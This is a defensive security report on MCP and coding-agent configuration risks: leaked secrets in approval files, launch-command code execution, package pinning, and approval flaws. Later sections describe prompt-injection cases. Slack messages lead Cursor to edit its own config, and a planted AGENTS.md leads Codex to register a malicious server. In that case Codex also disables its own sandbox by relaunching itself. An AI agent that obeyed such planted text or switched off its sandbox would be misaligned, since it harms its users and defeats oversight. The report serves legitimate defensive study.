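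To keep the approvals file out of Git, Claude Code adds the file's name to the user's global ignore list when it first writes the file inside a repository. That list applies to one account on one computer and isn't copied with the project. If Dana starts using Claude Code in an ordinary folder and later turns it into a repository, the rule may not exist yet when Git starts tracking the file. Once Git tracks a file, ignore rules no longer affect it, so later commits can include every new approval.

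Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, responded that the public files must have been "manually created and checked in," because the program ignores the file automatically. Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) includes this reply but also reports that in 539 of the 1,105 repositories Apiiro traced, a commit listing Claude as co-author had changed the file. These commits show that people weren't making all of the commits by hand, though they don't show who first added the file or whether the user asked for it. Cornelißen adds that Claude Code's instructions for writing commits warn the agent about `.env` and `credentials.json` but don't mention its own settings file.

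Apiiro reproduced the behavior with two recent models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and attributes it to the host application rather than the model. Of the 16 coding agents it compared, Claude Code was the only one confirmed to write the full approved command to a project file by default. Users had reported the problem in August 2025, but an automated program closed the report in January 2026 after 60 days without activity.

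Cherny recommends auto mode, in which classifiers handle routine permission requests so users don't have to maintain lists of rules. Users see fewer prompts and so have fewer occasions to save a command. But TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) reports that another commenter pointed out that auto mode can still save a sensitive command to the file. Cherny called this a "good catch." Anthropic plans to prototype a fix for auto mode and a basic secret scan, but it has given no date for either.

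Other files that agents use can leak in the same way. ironPeak's *Leaking secrets from the claud* warned in February 2026 that the project folders of several coding assistants were collecting secrets and ending up on GitHub. Radware's *The New .env* describes live keys in instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`, which an agent reads at the start of every session. Radware repeatedly saw a note on how to fix an "API key invalid" error.

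### Why secret scanners miss them

A secret scanner searches files for text that looks like a credential. Many services issue keys with a fixed prefix and a long random string, which a scanner can recognize almost anywhere. Passwords that people choose are harder to detect. In Dana's saved command, the password follows `PGPASSWORD=`, and a scanner with no rule for that variable name can't distinguish the password from an ordinary word.

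Apiiro ran two popular open-source scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, on the 1,122 files with secrets. Gitleaks flagged 564 files, TruffleHog flagged 643, and 215 were flagged by neither. At least one scanner therefore flagged 907 files, or 81%, but only 300 were flagged by both, so using both scanners catches considerably more than using either alone. The 81% may overstate their coverage, because a scanner that flags one key in a file can miss another in the same file. The test also excludes files with secrets that Apiiro's own method missed.

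A check built into the host could do better than a general scanner. Claude Code treats the text it is about to save as a command, so it could look specifically for the options and variables that carry passwords. If it only searched for known key formats, it would miss the same credentials that existing tools miss.

### Scanning the configuration itself

Server lists are easier to check than saved commands because they have a known structure. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents an open-source scanner that reads nine MCP configuration formats, including those of Claude Desktop, VS Code, Cursor and Windsurf. The scanner parses each file into its fields instead of treating it as plain text, so it can check for problems other than leaked keys, such as a file server with access to too many folders, as in Dana's third entry.

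Agent Audit looks for credentials in three steps. It first compares the text with more than 40 patterns for key prefixes, connection strings and common token formats. It then discards matches that look like placeholders, partly by measuring their Shannon entropy, which is high when a string uses many different characters about equally often. The formula is:

```
H = − Σ p(c) · log2 p(c)

p(c) = the share of the string taken up by character c
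```

Finally, it lowers its confidence in matches from test and example files, where fake keys are common. A few strings show what the entropy measure can and cannot separate:

| String | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| `xxxxxxxx` | 0 |
| `changeme` | 2.75 |
| `summer24` | 2.75 |
| A random key of 40 letters and digits | about 4.7 |

Entropy separates long random keys from placeholders very well, but it can't distinguish a weak password from a placeholder. `changeme` and `summer24` have identical scores because each has eight characters with one repeated. Even a random eight-character password can't score above 3. If Dana's database password were `summer24`, the connection-string pattern might find it and the entropy filter might discard it.

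Zhang and colleagues tested Agent Audit on 22 samples containing 42 known flaws. It found 40 of them and raised 6 false alarms, which gives a recall of 95.2% (the share of flaws it found) and a precision of 87.0% (the share of its warnings that were correct). Of two general code analyzers, Semgrep found 10 flaws and Bandit found 11, both with no false alarms.

These results are weak evidence of how Agent Audit compares with gitleaks or TruffleHog, because Semgrep and Bandit mainly look for dangerous program code. Zhang and colleagues also assembled the benchmark themselves, and only 12 of its flaws are leaked credentials. Agent Audit was less precise on MCP configurations than it was overall. It found all of the roughly ten configuration flaws in the benchmark, but its configuration rules also produced all six false alarms, so more than a third of its configuration warnings on these samples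 were wrong.

One of the two flaws Agent Audit missed was a credential in a Markdown file, the same format as `CLAUDE.md`. Zhang and colleagues describe no test on saved command approvals, so it is unclear how well the tool would handle those.

The scanner checks about 22,000 lines of Python in under a second, which is fast enough to run on every change. Many teams scan code on the server after a developer pushes it, but in a public repository the secret is already exposed by then. A scan on the developer's machine before each commit can keep the secret out of the history. Cornelißen advises teams to run both scans and to include agent folders and old commits.

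### Revoking a leaked key

Once a secret has been public, its owner has to assume somebody has copied it. In half of the repositories Apiiro examined, the file had been there for at least 217 days, and 211 forks of 74 repositories contained the same secrets. The owner can't delete those copies but can revoke the secret, which makes it useless.

Apiiro therefore advises replacing the credential first and cleaning up the repository afterwards. Dana would create a new tracker token, give it to the server and revoke the old one in the tracker's settings. The tracker's activity log, if it has one, might show whether anyone else had used the old token. For the database, Dana would have to change the administrator's password. Only then does it make sense to deal with the files. Cornelißen gives these commands for the approvals file:

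```
git ls-files .claude/
git log --all --oneline -- .claude/settings.local.json
git rm --cached .claude/settings.local.json
```

The first command shows whether Git currently tracks anything in the folder, and the second lists every past commit that changed the file. The third makes Git stop tracking the file without deleting it from the disk. Dana should then add the file's name to the project's own `.gitignore`, which every copy of the repository includes. For npm packages, Lakera recommends adding the `.claude/` folder to `.npmignore` too.

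Replacing a password can be more work than cleaning up a repository. Other programs at the shop may log in with the same administrator account, and each stops working until someone gives it the new password. Data from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that stole developers' credentials and published them on GitHub, suggest how widely secrets spread. On 6,943 affected machines, GitGuardian found 33,185 unique secrets in 294,842 places, or about nine places per secret.

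Many owners leave leaked credentials active for years. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% still worked a year later. These secrets included all kinds of credentials and were found before MCP existed. If the 2,117 valid secrets from MCP files last as long, about 1,350 of them will still work three or four years after GitGuardian found them.

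## How does a launch command become a way to run hostile code?

A launch command in Dana's `.mcp.json` can do harm as soon as the host runs it, whereas a secret in the same file does harm only if the wrong person gets it. It therefore matters a great deal who can choose the command.

A host has to run the command before it can exchange messages with a local server, so it can't tell in advance whether the command will start a server. If the command deletes a folder instead, the folder is gone before the host sends its first message, and the user sees only that the server failed. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, a technical report by a company that sells software-security products, describes this behavior in the official MCP libraries for every programming language.

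flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a commentary on the findings, condenses the criticism to "Execute first, validate second." But a host can't reverse the order, and a server's answer wouldn't prove much anyway. A hostile program can be a fully working tool server that also copies private keys in the background.

### A user's own file and a stranger's web form

A user who writes a launch command into a file on their own laptop gains no new power, because anyone who can edit that file can usually run the same command in a terminal.

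Many AI applications instead run on a company's server and let users add tool servers through a settings page. The application runs the launch command from those settings on the company's machine, under the application's account. A stranger who can fill in the form can therefore run programs on the same machine as the company's keys and other customers' data.

Both cases can use the same library call. In Python, only the origin of the values differs:

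```python
# The developer chose the program.
StdioServerParameters(command="python", args=["shop_server.py"])

# Whoever fills in the form chooses the program.
StdioServerParameters(command=form["command"], args=form["args"])
```

An application that runs on a laptop can still be open to attack from outside. GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, has a browser-based settings page that requires no login. According to OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, a hostile website could send a tool-server configuration to the copy of GPT Researcher on a visitor's machine, and the agent would then run the command in that configuration.

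### OX Security's disclosure

OX's investigation also began with GPT Researcher. The researchers entered a command that didn't start a real server, received an error and found that the command had run anyway. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that they first suspected an adapter made by LangChain, which makes software for building agents. They then traced the behavior to Anthropic's original MCP code.

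OX published its findings in April 2026, after more than 30 reports to software makers. The researchers had run commands on six live platforms with paying customers. The advisory sorts the attacks by how the attacker supplies the command:

| Route for the command | Named products |
|---|---|
| A settings page or web request that accepts launch commands | LangFlow, GPT Researcher, LiteLLM, Agent Zero, LangBot, Fay, Bisheng, Jaaz, Langchain-Chatchat |
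| The arguments of a program that the product allows | Flowise, Upsonic |
| Hidden instructions that make a coding agent edit its own configuration | Windsurf |
| An altered web request, although the settings page offers only remote servers | DocsGPT, Letta |

LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI applications, was among the easiest targets. It gave a session token to any visitor who requested one, and with that token the visitor could add a local server with any launch command. OX Security used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, to find more than 915 LangFlow installations on the public internet. OX reported the problem on January 11, 2026, and LangFlow's maintainers first acknowledged it directly on March 18.

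Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory, offered only remote servers in its settings page, but its source code still accepted local ones. The researchers intercepted the request behind the "Test connection" button, changed the server type and added a command, and Letta's production server ran it. Hiding an option in a settings page gives no protection if the program behind the page still accepts it.

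MaxKB, an AI assistant for companies, had the same flaw. It did not consistently check the connection type of imported tool files. NVD's *CVE-2026-54149 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes how a logged-in user could import a file with a hostile launch command and trigger the command through a chat. Version 2.10.0-lts fixed this.

The third row covers coding tools on a user's own machine. Windsurf was the only one where the attack needed no approval from the user. The others on OX's list, including Claude Code and Cursor, asked for at least one confirmation before the configuration changed, although the user might not understand what the change would do.

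### Checking the numbers

*Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, OX Security's summary for a general audience, lists ten vulnerabilities in a table. Each vulnerability should have its own CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw, but the table gives CVE-2026-33224 to both Bisheng and Jaaz.

The table's CVE number for Jaaz is wrong. OX's advisory lists Jaaz as CVE-2026-30616, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30616* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, confirms it. The evidence for Bisheng's number, CVE-2026-33224, is weaker. OX's advisory assigns it to Bisheng, but Vulners' *CVE-2026-33224* (2026), an entry in a commercial vulnerability database, connects the two only through press coverage. With Jaaz corrected, the table has ten different numbers, which matches OX's count.

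The two OX documents also differ on the fourth family of attacks. The advisory describes altered web requests, while the summary describes malicious listings in marketplaces for MCP servers. OX submitted a test entry to 11 marketplaces, and nine accepted it. The summary's table marks Bisheng as patched, but the advisory still lists all versions as affected, so operators of Bisheng should check with the project.

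The two headline figures measure different things. OX Security ties the 150 million to downloads of the official MCP libraries for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust. Every desktop host that uses one of these libraries adds to the total, even if no stranger can reach its settings, so the total is not a count of vulnerable installations.

According to *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, OX Security counted about 7,000 servers on public addresses and extrapolated to 200,000, almost 29 times as many. OX's summary gives the total as "up to" 200,000 and doesn't show the calculation. *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover*, OX's promotional page for the same research, instead lists "200K+ exposed servers" and reports 50 million downloads under a headline of 150 million.

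Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*, an independent scan, found 12,520 MCP services on 8,758 addresses, which gives some sense of scale but can't confirm the estimate. The scan counted tool servers that answer over the network, whereas the applications OX attacked start tool servers themselves. A scan can find such an application, but only testing can show whether it accepts a stranger's command.

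The tested products are much better evidence than the totals. OX has a commercial interest in large totals because its platform now flags this coding pattern for customers, but the affected projects confirmed several of the flaws by fixing them. In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, Smimite, who develops an MCP server, considers the report worth reading but finds its technical result narrower than the headline suggests.

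### Should the official libraries prevent it?

OX wanted Anthropic to change the libraries so that every application built on them would become safer at the same time. It proposed an allowlist, which would limit users to commands the application's developer had approved in advance. It also proposed manifest-only launching, in which the library starts only servers described in a manifest, a file that declares how to run them. The mildest proposal was a setting with an alarming name that developers would have to switch on before the library ran arbitrary commands. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that OX also proposed sandboxing commands at the protocol level.

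Anthropic declined and called the behavior "expected." ITPro reports that Anthropic told OX this was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change." Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with adapters that start local servers, but left input checking to developers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* notes that Anthropic gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation in December 2025 but still maintains the official libraries.

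Anthropic's quoted reply applies to a coding tool that asks Dana before it edits a configuration file, but not to LangFlow or Letta, where the attacker sends a web request and the machine's owner never sees a permission prompt.

A broader and stronger defense of the design is that the library's job is to start a program on the local machine, and it can't detect whether a developer or a stranger chose the value of `command`. A software developer commenting below the Tom's Hardware article argued that filtering would either break legitimate commands or limit users to a small fixed set of them. An attacker who controls the server's code could also put the malicious part in that code instead of in the command.

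Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* reports a related comparison from the security company ARMO, that starting a local server is no more dangerous than running `git clone` or `npm install`. The comparison is fair for Dana's laptop. But several of the products OX tested did the equivalent of letting visitors install any package they liked on the service's machines, which a careful web service wouldn't allow.

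OX's best evidence is how often developers get this wrong. The advisory lists five related flaws that other researchers had already reported separately. One was in MCP Inspector, the official tool for testing MCP servers. If the protocol's own developers can make the mistake, a note in a security policy probably won't stop other developers from making it.

A safer default in a shared library can also reach many projects quickly. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) collects 24 confirmed MCP vulnerabilities disclosed by February 2026 and attributes 18 of them at least partly to poor input validation. The collection is incomplete, as it omits the MCP Inspector flaw. In one of its cases, the official TypeScript library did not protect local servers from malicious websites by default. Its maintainers turned that protection on by default in version 1.24.0, and projects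 received it when they updated. The case shows that the maintainers can change an unsafe default when a sensible alternative exists.

A sensible default is harder to find for launch commands. A compulsory allowlist would stop Dana from running a server Dana wrote that morning. The opt-in setting would require desktop hosts to add one line of code. A developer could still switch it on carelessly, but reviewers and automated scanners could find it easily. Forkast's *The Model Context Protocol Reaches a Security Inflection Point* (2026) described the conflict between the protocol's design and its vulnerabilities as central to the debate over agent infrastructure in August 2026, four months after the disclosure.

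Operators of web services don't need to wait for the libraries to change. If users only need remote servers, the application can reject every local-server entry, as long as it checks the request itself and not just the settings page. If they need local servers, it can offer a menu of fixed commands.

### Why a list of program names fails

Flowise, a tool for building agents, accepted only certain programs, such as `python`, `npm` and `npx`, and removed special characters from the input. OX Security bypassed both controls in one step, because `npx` has an option that runs whatever command follows it. Upsonic, a library for building agents, had the same weakness. NVD's *CVE-2026-30625 Detail* records that Upsonic's allowed programs accepted arguments that could run other commands, and that Upsonic responded by adding a warning in version 0.72.0.

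Removing special characters stops an attacker from inserting a second command into a line of text that a shell interprets. It didn't help here because the attacker could choose the program's arguments directly and didn't need a second command.

Flowise could block the dangerous option, but `npx` would still fetch and run packages from a public registry where anyone can publish. An attacker could upload hostile code under a harmless name and then submit a launch command that looks just like Dana's. `python` can likewise run code supplied as an argument. An allowlist is useful only if it also covers the arguments:

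| What the allowlist fixes | What an attacker can still choose |
|---|---|
| Program name, such as `npx` | Any package, and options that run other commands |
| Program and package name | The version, and arguments such as a folder or database address |
| Program, package, version and every argument | Nothing in the command itself |

With the strictest list, users can only choose from preset options. This works well for a company that supports ten known servers, but less well for a general library, whose maintainers can't list every server that people might write.

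Manifest-only launching has a similar limit. A manifest could stop someone from replacing a server's command, but it wouldn't reveal whether the server's code is hostile, because a malicious publisher can write an accurate manifest. Somebody would have to review the packages, and OX's marketplace test suggests that few marketplaces did. SecurityWeek identifies GitHub as the exception in OX's tests, so a marketplace can impose controls before it lists a server.

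### Packages that change without an edit

Dana's launch commands can become dangerous even if nobody touches `.mcp.json`. The issue-tracker entry names a package but no version:

```json
"args": ["-y", "@example/issue-tracker-server"]
```

`npx` first looks for the package in the project's installed packages. If it isn't there, recent versions of npm check the registry for the newest release and download it unless the machine already has that release. Older versions may keep using an earlier download. With a recent version, whatever the publisher uploaded last night can run on Dana's laptop this morning. The configuration hasn't changed, so Dana has no change to review, and the `-y` flag suppresses the prompt.

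This happened to users of `postmark-mcp`, an npm package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that the package's developer, who had no connection to Postmark, had published 15 harmless versions and then added one line in version 1.0.16. The new line blind-copied the developer on every outgoing message, potentially including invoices and password-reset links, while agents kept sending email as before.

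A strict allowlist of program and package names would have accepted version 1.0.16, because the launch command hadn't changed. A sandbox might not have stopped it either, since the server needed access to Postmark to work and used that access to send the copies.

A trustworthy publisher can also lose control of a package. VentureBeat reports that Mini Shai-Hulud, the malware that steals credentials from developers' machines, published 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages in six minutes on May 11, 2026. It had taken over the release system of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. The packages carried valid and accurate provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built, even though the attacker controlled the build.

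### Pinning and its limits

Pinning means naming an exact version in the launch command. Dana looks up the release that has been working and adds its number:

```json
"args": ["-y", "@example/issue-tracker-server@1.4.2"]
```

npm doesn't allow a publisher to upload different contents under a version number that already exists. If the publisher turns hostile in version 1.4.3, Dana's entry continues to run 1.4.2. Someone who had pinned `postmark-mcp` to an earlier version would not have received the extra line.

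The pin doesn't cover the other packages that the server needs. A package usually accepts a range of versions for each of its dependencies, so the same pinned server can install different code on different days:

```
@example/issue-tracker-server   1.4.2     exactly this version
  needs example-http-helper     ^2.1.0    any 2.x version from 2.1.0 upward
```

If an attacker publishes a hostile version 2.1.9 of the helper, a fresh installation of the pinned server may include it. To close this gap, Dana can install the server as one of the project's own packages. npm then writes a lock file that records the exact version and a cryptographic fingerprint of every package, including indirect dependencies. The command `npm ci` installs exactly that set and stops if a download doesn't match its fingerprint. The launch command can then start the installed copy directly:

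```json
"issues": {
  "command": "node",
  "args": ["node_modules/@example/issue-tracker-server/dist/index.js"],
  "env": { "TRACKER_TOKEN": "EXAMPLE-TRACKER-TOKEN" }
}
```

The exact path depends on the package. This entry downloads nothing when a session starts, so new code arrives only when someone deliberately updates the project's packages and the lock file changes. The token is still in plain text, and the process can still access everything Dana's account can.

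Pinning a server to one version also keeps that version's flaws. Anthropic's MCP server for Git has a `--repository` setting that is supposed to confine it to one repository. As He and colleagues describe, versions before 2025.12.17 didn't check paths properly and could operate outside that repository. Another critical flaw let crafted arguments run commands. A user who pinned version 2025.12.17 to get both fixes would still have had a different flaw. *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out* (rulestack, 2026) reports that a nested `.git` file could take the server outside its permitted repository until version 2026.10.28.

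Leaving out the version doesn't guarantee an update, though. `uvx`, the Python counterpart of `npx`, normally reuses the copy it downloaded on the first run, so an unpinned entry may run a months-old version with known flaws on one laptop and the newest release on another. A pin at least lets everyone on the team see which version they have.

Updating immediately gets Dana security fixes sooner but risks installing a hostile release before anyone has noticed it. A reasonable routine is to wait a few days before accepting ordinary releases and to install urgent security fixes at once. Listing the servers among the project's packages makes this easier, because the usual update tools can then propose new versions for review. This routine doesn't protect Dana if the first version chosen was already malicious.

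### One-click installation

Many websites offer a button or link that adds a tool server to a host, so the user doesn't have to edit the configuration file. The link contains the launch command, so the website's author chooses what will run. Before version 0.13.0, the desktop host Dive had a flaw, described by He and colleagues, that let a malicious link add a server or replace an existing one without adequate confirmation from the user.

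Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* sets four requirements for hosts that offer one-click installation of local servers. The host must:

- show the exact command, including all arguments, without shortening it
- identify the step as potentially dangerous because it runs code on the user's system
- obtain explicit approval before it continues
- let the user cancel

The ban on shortening matters because an attacker can begin a long command with a familiar package name and put the harmful part at the end, where a narrow dialog would cut it off. The guidance also recommends, but doesn't require, that hosts run the server in a sandbox and highlight suspicious patterns such as `sudo`, which requests administrator rights.

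These rules protect users best against commands that look suspicious. A host that followed all of them would show Dana `npx -y @example/issue-tracker-server` in full, with a warning. The command contains none of the suspicious patterns that the guidance lists, and Dana could not tell from it whether the package is malicious. A more useful dialog would also name the publisher, the exact version and its release date, and would warn Dana if the command did not pin a version.

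## Can a project or the agent itself change the configuration?

Pinning the issue tracker's version protects Dana only until someone edits its entry in `.mcp.json`. Every colleague who can commit to the shop's repository can change that file, and so can Claude Code, because Dana lets it edit the project's files.

### How a colleague's edit reaches other machines

Teams keep agent settings in the repository so that everyone works with the same servers, formatting rules and permissions. In *Caught in the Hook*, Check Point security researchers Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) point out that anyone who can commit to the repository can also change these settings.

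Suppose a contributor replaces the issue tracker's launch command. Dana gets the new entry with the next `git pull`. When Dana then starts a session, the host runs the new command unless a consent prompt stops it, so the contributor doesn't need access to Dana's laptop to change what runs on it.

An outsider can also change the configuration. Donenfeld and Vanunu describe attackers who hide the change in a pull request (a proposed edit that a maintainer reviews), publish a useful-looking project that contains it, or take over one employee's account. Reviewers tend to see settings files as background data and check them less carefully than program code.

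Criminals already use project settings this way. Google Cloud describes a malicious `tasks.json`, a file that VS Code reads when a user opens a project folder. It led the user to download and run code from GitHub while hiding the details of the command. A human analyst confirmed that the file was malicious, and Google linked it to an attacker it tracks. `tasks.json` doesn't configure tool servers, but like the files that do, it can start programs.

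### Three flaws in Claude Code

Check Point researchers tested what a hostile repository could do through `.claude/settings.json`, the project-level file for Claude Code's general settings. They reported three flaws to Anthropic in the second half of 2025.

The first involved hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, for example to tidy the code after each edit. The researchers added a hook that opened the Calculator app when a session started. Claude Code first showed a dialog that asked whether to trust the folder and mentioned that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission." The Calculator opened as soon as the researchers accepted the dialog. They had expected a second prompt, because Claude Code normally asks before it runs a shell command. Anthropic responded by making the warning clearer, so the protection still depends on the user reading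 it.

By the time the researchers examined tool servers, the new dialog warned that commands in `.mcp.json` might run. They therefore looked for a way around it and found two settings, `enableAllProjectMcpServers` and `enabledMcpjsonServers`, that approve a project's servers in advance. Teams use them to spare new colleagues the setup. But the settings could also come from the repository, which could then approve its own servers:

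```
.mcp.json               lists the servers and their launch commands
.claude/settings.json   approves those servers
```

With both files in place, the Calculator opened on top of the trust dialog before the user had answered it. Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it starts no project server until the user agrees, whatever the repository's settings contain.

The third flaw exposed the user's Anthropic API key without starting any program. A repository could set `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, the environment variable for the address where Claude Code sends its requests to the model. When the researchers pointed it at a monitoring tool on their own machine, they saw several requests go out before they had answered the trust dialog, and every request included their full API key. If the address had belonged to an attacker, starting Claude Code in the folder would have been enough to give the key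 away.

A stolen key could also expose colleagues' files. Anthropic lets a team's API keys share a workspace, and files stored there belong to the workspace rather than to a single key. Users normally can't download uploaded files, but the researchers could download a copy that they asked Claude to make. Anthropic fixed the flaw by holding back all requests until the user confirms the trust dialog.

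| What the repository's settings could do | Reported | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run hooks after a vague trust dialog | July 21, 2025 | August 26, 2025 | 36 |
| Approve the repository's own tool servers | September 3, 2025 | September 22, 2025 | 19 |
| Send the user's API key to another address | October 28, 2025 | December 28, 2025 | 61 |

Check Point published all three on February 25, 2026, after the last fix.

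### Settings that took effect before consent

In the second and third cases, Claude Code applied settings from an untrusted repository before the user agreed to trust it. For the hooks, the trust dialog appeared first but didn't mention that they would run, so accepting it was hardly consent to them.

A host can safely read a project's settings before the user answers the dialog, and must do so if the dialog is to describe them, but it can't safely act on any of them until the user answers. Mistakes are easy to make in a program with many settings, because each new feature may read the project's file at a different point during start-up. Anthropic closed the three gaps one at a time, and more followed. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reported in July that Anthropic had shipped three patches for this type of flaw in six months.

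Other companies made the same mistake. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64109* (2025) describes a flaw in the test version of Cursor's command-line tool, which started a repository's tool server without warning as soon as the user opened the project. Cursor fixed it in September 2025. More than a year later, KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten* (2026), a German overview of five recent security notices, includes two more cases. JetBrains' Junie CLI started tool servers from other people's projects, and Z.ai's ZCode connected to a repository's servers without asking the user.

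### Approval tied to a name

Even a well-timed approval prompt can fail if the host doesn't record exactly what the user approved. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) describes MCPoison, a flaw in the Cursor editor. Cursor asked the user to approve each new server in a project but recorded only the server's name. If someone later changed the command or arguments under that name, Cursor ran the new command without asking again.

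An attacker could therefore commit a harmless entry, wait for colleagues to approve it and then replace the command. Cursor would run the replacement when a colleague fetched the change, and again each time they opened the project. According to the GCVE (2025) record, an entry in a public vulnerability database, the attacker needed write access to either the shared repository or the file on the victim's machine. That rules out most strangers, but not a disgruntled colleague or someone using a stolen account.

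Check Point reported the flaw on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on July 29. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, so the researchers tested the new version and found that it required approval again after any change to an entry, even an added space.

### An agent that edits its own configuration

Cursor fixed a second flaw, CurXecute, in the same month. The attacker needed no access to the repository, because the agent made the edit. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) explains how the attack could begin with an ordinary tool server. Suppose a developer has connected Cursor to the messaging service Slack and asks it to summarize recent messages. An attacker has posted instructions for the agent in a public channel. The Slack server passes them on as data, but the model may treat them as a request and add a new entry to `mcp.json`.

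Cursor showed the edit as a suggestion that the user could reject, but it had already saved the edit to disk. It started any new server in that file immediately, so the command ran before the user could respond. This second half of the flaw is a programming decision that has little to do with language models. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) lists reloading after a change to the file as one of the usual ways hosts update their servers. Claude Code reads `.mcp.json` only at the start of a session, which would delay such an attack but not prevent it.

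Abu's company, Aim Labs, reported CurXecute on July 7, 2025. Cursor's developers had a patch ready the next day, but users didn't get it until version 1.3 came out three weeks later. The GCVE (2025) record for this flaw lists 1.3.9 as the first safe version, so anyone still on an early 1.3 release should update.

The two sources also describe the gap differently. Abu's account concerns the user-level file in the home directory. According to the GCVE record, Cursor required approval to change an existing hidden settings file in the project but not to create a new one. A project without an `mcp.json` was therefore easier to attack than one that already had the file.

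### Planted instructions in the Downloads folder

An October 2026 case shows how far an agent can go in changing its own setup. Many coding agents start a session by reading `AGENTS.md`, a text file in which developers describe how the project works and what the agent should do. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reports that the company, which sells monitoring for AI agents, found a malicious `AGENTS.md` in a customer's Downloads folder and stopped the agent before any harmful code ran.

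Nobody found out how the file got there, but a website could have saved it. A web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click and set its name and contents. Operating systems block downloaded programs until the user approves them, but they don't do this for text files.

The file targeted Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In Forever's tests, Codex followed its instructions and registered a new tool server in its user-wide settings, with a launch command that installed a malicious package. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) adds that Codex's sandbox blocked the download at first. Codex then started a second copy of itself with the sandbox and approvals turned off. Because the entry was in the user-wide settings, every later session would run the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened.

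Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, reports that Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. The high rate applies to one carefully written 13-kilobyte file that looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Codex refused short requests to install the package. It follows an `AGENTS.md` only in folders it trusts, but Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there.

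Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers wrote a different file for it, which described a new service address as a company's internal gateway. Claude Code switched to that address about half the time, and the user's login token then went to the researchers' server. The switch changed `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, the same setting Check Point had reported a year earlier. Anthropic's fix had stopped Claude Code from using a hostile address before the user trusted the folder, but it didn't stop the agent from writing one into a folder the user already trusted.

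KIberblick credits Claude Code's approval prompt with stopping the other half of the attempts. The evidence for that is thin, because Claude also often refuses suspicious changes by itself, and the 50% figure doesn't separate the model's refusals from a person's.

About half of Forever's customers run an agent in the Downloads folder. The share of developers who do so could be lower, since a customer is presumably a company and would be counted even if only one employee did it.

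Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys an `AGENTS.md` is working as intended. That is reasonable for reading the file, but a project's instructions rarely need to add a launch command to user settings that apply to every other project, and OpenAI could require a person to confirm that step. Until hosts require such confirmation, KIberblick advises starting agents only in known project folders, never in Downloads or the home directory, and checking the user-level settings for unfamiliar servers.

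### Tying approval to the contents of an entry

The direct remedy for MCPoison is to remember what the user approved. A host can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of some data that changes completely if anyone alters a single character:

```
fingerprint = SHA-256(command, args, env, url, headers)

first approval      save the fingerprint with the server's name
each later start    calculate it again and ask the user if it differs
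```

The host has to keep the saved fingerprints outside the repository and away from the agent. Otherwise an attacker could change the entry and the approval together, as in Check Point's second finding. The host should also calculate the fingerprint after replacing references such as `${NAME}` in the command, arguments and address, because a changed variable can alter what runs without altering the entry.

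A host that relied only on a list of approved names, such as Claude Code's `enabledMcpjsonServers` setting, couldn't detect whether a server's configuration entry had changed since the user approved it.

Even a fingerprint covers only the entry, not the program that the entry starts:

| What happens after approval | Approval tied to the name | Approval tied to the contents |
|---|---|---|
| Someone adds another server | The host asks | The host asks |
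| Someone replaces the launch command | The new command runs | The host asks |
| Someone edits a script that the command starts | The new script runs | The new script runs |
| The publisher updates an unpinned package | The new version runs | The new version runs |

Dana has already dealt with the case in the last row by installing the server from a lock file. The third row matters for teams that keep their own server in the repository. To cover that case, the host would have to include the script and everything it loads in the fingerprint, so developers who work on the server would see a prompt after every edit.

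Cursor's rule that even an added space requires approval is simple and safe, but it causes needless prompts when only the formatting has changed. A host could avoid these by comparing the fields instead of the raw text. Dana would still see a prompt after replacing the tracker token, as long as the token is part of the entry.

### Keeping the agent out of its own settings

Renewed approval would probably not have helped much in the Codex case if the agent could also have edited the record of approvals. A stronger rule would bar the agent from writing to the configuration at all. Dana would add new servers by hand, which takes a minute and happens rarely.

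If a host enforces this only in its own editing tool, an agent can still change the files with shell commands. Prompts about individual commands can also mislead. Adversa AI's *SymJack* describes an attack in which the developer approves what looks like copying a video, while the agent's tool-server configuration changes. Mascellino's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz found a related flaw in six such tools. The check therefore has to apply to the file that the operating system finally writes, not to the name in the prompt.

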